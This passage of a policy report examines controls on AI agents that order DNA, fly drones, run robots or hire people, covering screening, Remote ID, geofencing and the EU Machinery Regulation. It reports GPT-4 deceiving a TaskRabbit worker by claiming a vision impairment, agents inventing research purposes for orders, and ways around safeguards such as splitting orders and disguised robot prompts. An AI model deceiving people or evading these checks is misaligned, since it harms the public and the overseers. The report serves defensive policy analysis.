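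Reviewer fatigue is a bigger danger than cost. Reviewers who see more than 100 false alerts for each real one will be tempted to approve the next order quickly. If they wrongly cleared 10% of the dangerous orders the software flagged, about ten more would get through, over three times as many as the software missed. Improving the software's detection rate from 97% to 99% would catch only two more.

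Reducing false alarms would help reviewers more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders instead of 1%, it would produce about 1,100 alerts, and one in 11 would be real. The customer check can also help, because staff can resolve an alert faster if they know the laboratory studies that organism. They should not approve the order on that basis alone, because a dangerous order could come from a respectable institution.

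### When software designs the experiment and places the order

AI systems already direct laboratory work. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory so that the model could propose experiments, have the equipment run them, and use the results to plan the next round.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a project in which Google's Gemini designed short strands of DNA meant to bind to particular proteins, analysed the laboratory results and diagnosed failures over three rounds. The target proteins were harmless human ones, and people verified the protocols and conclusions. IDT, which made the DNA, screened both the customer and the sequences. It did not need to know that a model had designed the sequences in order to check them.

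The customer check is less robust. Suppose a company uses one agent to design proteins and another to buy materials. The purchasing agent logs in to the company's verified account, submits the sequence and states a research purpose. The supplier has correctly identified the company, but perhaps no one at the company has looked at the order. The agent can also answer the supplier's questions, and a language model can write a plausible research purpose in seconds, whether or not it is true.

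For most DNA orders, the supplier only needs to know who is responsible for the account. For a flagged order, the supplier should speak to a named scientist or the institution's biosafety officer, using contact details that did not come from the agent. A signed approval, similar to an AP2 mandate, could show that a scientist had authorised the exact sequence, but it would provide little protection if the scientist approved hundreds of sequences a day without reading them.

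When an automated laboratory orders DNA for an outside client, the supplier may check the laboratory and never learn who wanted the experiment. Foreign resellers of cloud computing created the same problem for American investigators. The laboratory is better placed than the supplier to make these checks, because it knows its client and sees the whole experiment, including steps that use no newly ordered DNA.

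No rule discussed here requires a laboratory to do this for every client. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) announce a Sentinel Bio programme on automated laboratories and contract research firms. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. They think many current screening protocols may become inadequate as agents grow more capable, unless the protocols are updated further.

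### Suppliers and machines outside the checks

The most obvious way to avoid screening is to order from a supplier that doesn't do it. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the 700 or more known suppliers have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, but a customer in a country without screening rules may face no check.

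American buying power could narrow this gap. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US buys 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA, and suggest that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US. The estimate of half assumes a rule for the whole US market. The November policy covers only federally funded buyers, so it will put less pressure on foreign suppliers. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen.

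Benchtop synthesisers are harder to supervise because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that federal guidance in 2023 recommended restricting who could use these machines, recording what they made and protecting them against tampering. The 2024 framework covered sales of the machines. The new policy also requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. If an agent runs the laboratory, the control belongs in the machine, because no employee of an outside supplier will see the sequence.

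But the requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which reports on an article in the journal Science, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as saying that many older machines are still in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. Gronvall also points out that dangerous work does not always begin with newly made DNA, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

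Another known weakness is that customers can avoid detection by splitting an order, so it is important that suppliers and authorities can connect related orders.

These gaps are a reason to extend the checks rather than abandon them, provided someone pays for the work. Under the policy, NIST must write the standards, test the screeners and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but only if funding is available. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

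## Drones and robots: identification, flight limits and machine safety rules

The new US policy on DNA requires benchtop synthesisers to block unauthorised jobs automatically. Drones and robots can also have built-in limits. Regulators require some of these limits and leave others to manufacturers. They wrote most of the rules with human operators in mind. How well a limit works against an AI agent depends largely on which part of the machine enforces it.

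### From the model's command to the motor

Suppose an agent is using a robot arm to put a box on a warehouse shelf. The model produces a command, such as a position for the arm's hand. The scaffolding sends it to the robot's programming interface, the set of commands that the manufacturer lets outside software send. A low-level controller works out the angle of each joint and adjusts the motors many times a second. A separate safety circuit stops the motors if someone presses the emergency button or steps through a light beam around the arm.

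机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model chose where the hand should go and conventional software moved the joints. The model was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second, and the robot ran for only five seconds. Many humanoid robots use two models, one that plans the task and another that turns the plan into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

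| Layer | What it receives | What a rule can require, whatever the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions and camera images | Very little, since the rule would have to address the model itself |
| Programming interface | Commands, such as a position or speed | Reject commands outside a permitted area; record who sent them |
| Low-level controller | Target positions and sensor readings | Cap speed and force |
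| Safety circuit | Signals from emergency buttons and sensors that detect people | Stop the machine safely despite any other command |

A force limit in the controller works like a card issuer's spending limit, because it applies to every command from every source. It also has the same weakness, since the controller can keep the arm from striking a worker but has no information about whether the arm is pouring the right chemical into a tank.

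### Remote ID

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, requires most drones to carry Remote ID. The rule covers drones above 250 grams and lighter ones flown for business. The drone continuously broadcasts an identification number, its position, height and speed, and the position of its controller or take-off point. The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so only nearby receivers can pick it up. The FAA can then match the number to a registered owner.

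If a property company's agent used a drone to inspect a roof near an airport, a police officer with a receiver could find the controller, and the FAA could name the company. The signal would not show that software had chosen the route. If the agent ran in a data centre and sent its commands through a laptop on site, the officer would find the laptop. That would usually identify someone responsible, which is the purpose of the system.

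A drone with built-in Remote ID equipment must be unable to take off if the equipment is not working. This is Remote ID's only preventive feature. It does not stop a drone that broadcasts correctly from entering restricted airspace, even if the drone is flying straight at a runway.

Identification also depends on someone receiving the signal and acting on it. *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. Local police may lack the equipment to read the signals, and the FAA had not developed resources to help them use the system in enforcement. These findings are about police use of Remote ID and do not show how many drones comply.

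The FAA has been able to penalise operators without Remote ID since a grace period ended in March 2024. Enforcement was difficult before then. In 2019 GAO reported that the FAA had trouble getting enough evidence to investigate possible violations. GAO also met with 11 district offices, and inspectors at almost all of them saw their limited knowledge of drones as a problem. Remote ID should make evidence easier to get, but only if an officer is close enough to record the broadcast.

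### DJI's flight limits

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, once had a stronger control called geofencing. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones (Fortune, 2015). By default, they would not take off in these zones or fly into them, though users with verified accounts could unlock some of them. Geofencing would have worked against an AI agent because the drone itself blocked the command.

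In January 2025 DJI removed these limits in the United States, after making similar changes in Europe in 2024. It replaced its own maps with FAA data and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots see an alert they can dismiss (DJI, 2025). DJI needed no permission because the FAA does not require manufacturers to use geofencing, as an official confirmed in PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025).

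The change matters more for agents than for careful human pilots. A warning helps a person who has strayed towards an airport by mistake, but software that operates the app can dismiss it like any other message. Some of the smallest drones now have neither geofencing nor a Remote ID requirement. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, geofencing used to apply to models below 250 grams, which do not need Remote ID when people fly them for fun.

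DJI said the update gave control back to operators. Its former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. One accident that month is weak evidence for either side. On 8 January a DJI drone hit and damaged a firefighting aircraft in California. AOPA, an aircraft owners' and pilots' association, noted that the aircraft appeared to have stayed outside the restricted area, so geofencing might not have prevented the collision.

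A private company's map can be wrong, and geofencing based on it can ground a drone that the authorities have cleared to fly. A law could avoid most of these problems by limiting mandatory geofencing to a short list of places such as runways, basing it on official data, and giving authorised operators a quick way to unlock it.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

An agent is most useful as a pilot when nobody has to watch the drone, but American rules still generally require the pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, to keep it in view. For business flights, a certified person must also be able to take control. A company normally needs a waiver or another special approval from the FAA to fly a drone beyond view. One FAA programme to replace waivers with standing rules had recorded 70,563 flights when its first phase ended in 2024.

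The FAA proposed such rules, known as Part 108, in August 2025. A company would get a permit or certificate for its operations and name a supervisor responsible for them, and the drones would largely fly themselves. This would suit AI agents because legal responsibility would rest with an organisation instead of a person flying the drone.

According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final rule had still not appeared on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. The White House office that reviews regulations had held it since July. The most disputed clause would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to these drones in some areas. A drone's software cannot avoid an aircraft it does not detect, but the clause would put part of the burden of avoiding collisions on pilots of small planes who have never needed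 a transmitter.

### What models can do with a robot

Flying is a fairly simple physical task because there is little in the air to touch. Handling objects is harder, and the best recent result is for a narrow job. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One Google DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

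DeepMind reported a 96% success rate but did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed. If the rate applies to each bracket, a robot that sorts 1,000 brackets in a shift would make about 40 mistakes, which is tolerable for brackets but not for medicines.

General-purpose language models can now do some of this work without a specialised robotics model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

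Tests on real machines are useful because a simulation cannot reproduce every slip and collision. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra perform 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

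Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. But language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. A rule that covered only dedicated robotics models would miss these two top-ranked systems.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. DeepMind tests this with several hundred prompts that disguise a harmful instruction to a robot as a normal one. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. About one in 200 still succeeded, and someone determined to misuse a robot can keep trying. A limit on the robot's speed or force applies however the request is worded.

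### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make many such limits compulsory for new machines. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers industrial robots but not aircraft. Before selling a machine in the EU, the manufacturer must assess its risks and design it to meet a long list of safety requirements. National authorities can order an unsafe product off the market.

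Several of the requirements apply to the layers below the model. Connecting the machine to another device, even a remote one, must not create a hazardous situation, and neither must an error in the control system's logic, a lost wireless connection or a foreseeable attack by an outsider. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it receives a stop command. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning. The machine must also keep records of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years.

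Further duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Most language models stop learning once their training ends, so a manufacturer might argue that a robot run by one is not self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), a certification firm, warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. Until the authorities or a court settle the question, a cautious manufacturer would treat any trained model that performs a safety function as covered.

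Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessment, two of which cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety. Those two categories don't include a model that only decides which box to move.

Suppose a German warehouse buys a new humanoid in March 2027 and has GPT-6.2 Astra run it through the programming interface.

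| Arrangement | Does the AI need an outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| The model picks the tasks; a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes near | No, though the scanner has its own approval procedure |
| A trained vision system decides when someone is too close | Yes, if its behaviour counts as self-evolving |
| The warehouse later switches to another model | Only if the new model takes on a safety function of that kind |

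The first arrangement is the sensible one, and the regulation encourages it by making it cheaper to approve. This arrangement lets a company use an unpredictable model for the work as long as a simpler system protects people nearby.

Humanoid robots make this separation difficult. A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop safely when it loses power, but a robot on two legs may fall on someone. It has to keep its balance to stop safely, so its balancing software becomes part of the safety system. If that software uses machine learning, it may need an outside assessment even though the general-purpose model does not.

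The "defined task" is also a problem because it is harder to specify than the movement space, which engineers can set in metres and have the controller enforce. Manufacturers sell general-purpose humanoids on the promise that they can do almost anything, and a task defined as "warehouse work" excludes very little. The requirement would be much more useful if authorities insisted on a specific list of tasks, though that would remove some of the reason for buying a humanoid.

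A company that changes the model takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". The change can be purely digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen it, and it must create or increase a risk that calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer that advertises that customers can connect any model can hardly call a new one unforeseen, and should have covered it in the original risk assessment.

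In July 2026 the European Union also changed the rules so that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should save manufacturers from having to do two separate assessments, but says the result will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, robots may be on sale under the new machine rules before the detailed AI requirements apply. Machines already on the market under the old directive can remain on sale.

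### Home-built machines

A person who wants a robot without these limits can build one. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm, which cost about $150 according to 机器之心. The same model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. An arm this small is not very dangerous, and the model's precision is still poor.

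The law also covers home-built machines. The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer, and American hobbyists generally have to add a Remote ID transmitter to a home-built drone or fly it at an approved site. But no shop, importer or certifier handles the finished machine, so the authorities will probably learn of a violation only after an accident.

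Building a large humanoid is much harder, which gives governments more control over the supply. In July 2026 the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The ban would apply based on where a robot was made, so it would not limit what an agent could do with an American one.

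### People hired by agents

An agent that can pay a person to do a job does not need a robot. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers operated the website for the model, so the test showed that it could deceive a worker but not that it could manage the whole process alone.

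RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was built for AI agents to hire people. Agents can search its listings and book people for errands such as collecting a parcel or taking photographs. Soon after the launch, a Wired reporter offered to work through the site and earned nothing in two days. There are no good figures on how much work agents now commission, but nothing technical prevents an agent from using ordinary job sites through its user's account.

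The worker is a gatekeeper who, unlike a card issuer or motor controller, can see what is happening on the spot and refuse to continue. But someone who controls an agent can divide a job so that no worker sees enough to be suspicious. For example, one person could buy a chemical, another could collect the package, and a third could leave it at an address. Criminals already use couriers this way, and an agent could make it cheaper to recruit and direct them.

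Labour law mostly addresses how workers are treated. Software cannot be an employer, so a worker hired through an AI agent would normally have a contract with the agent's user, the company that operates the agent or the platform. In the United States, a person who runs one errand will usually count as an independent contractor and so has no right to the federal minimum wage.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. These duties apply to platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A website that only lists people for outside agents to hire may not be covered, even if a client's agent sets every detail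 of the job.

Identity rules also focus on the wrong party for this purpose. EU tax law requires platforms to collect the names and tax numbers of people who sell their services, but not of those who buy them, so the worker is easier to trace than the client who gave the instructions. The client may be identifiable from a card payment, but possibly not from a stablecoin payment.

The AI Act gives workers some protection. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A worker who knows a request comes from an AI can ask who is behind it, but has no right to an answer. Job platforms could fill this gap by verifying the person responsible for each agent and giving workers a way to reach that person before they accept a job. This would be a small burden for ordinary errands, and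 workers would have a good reason to decline if a client refused to be named.
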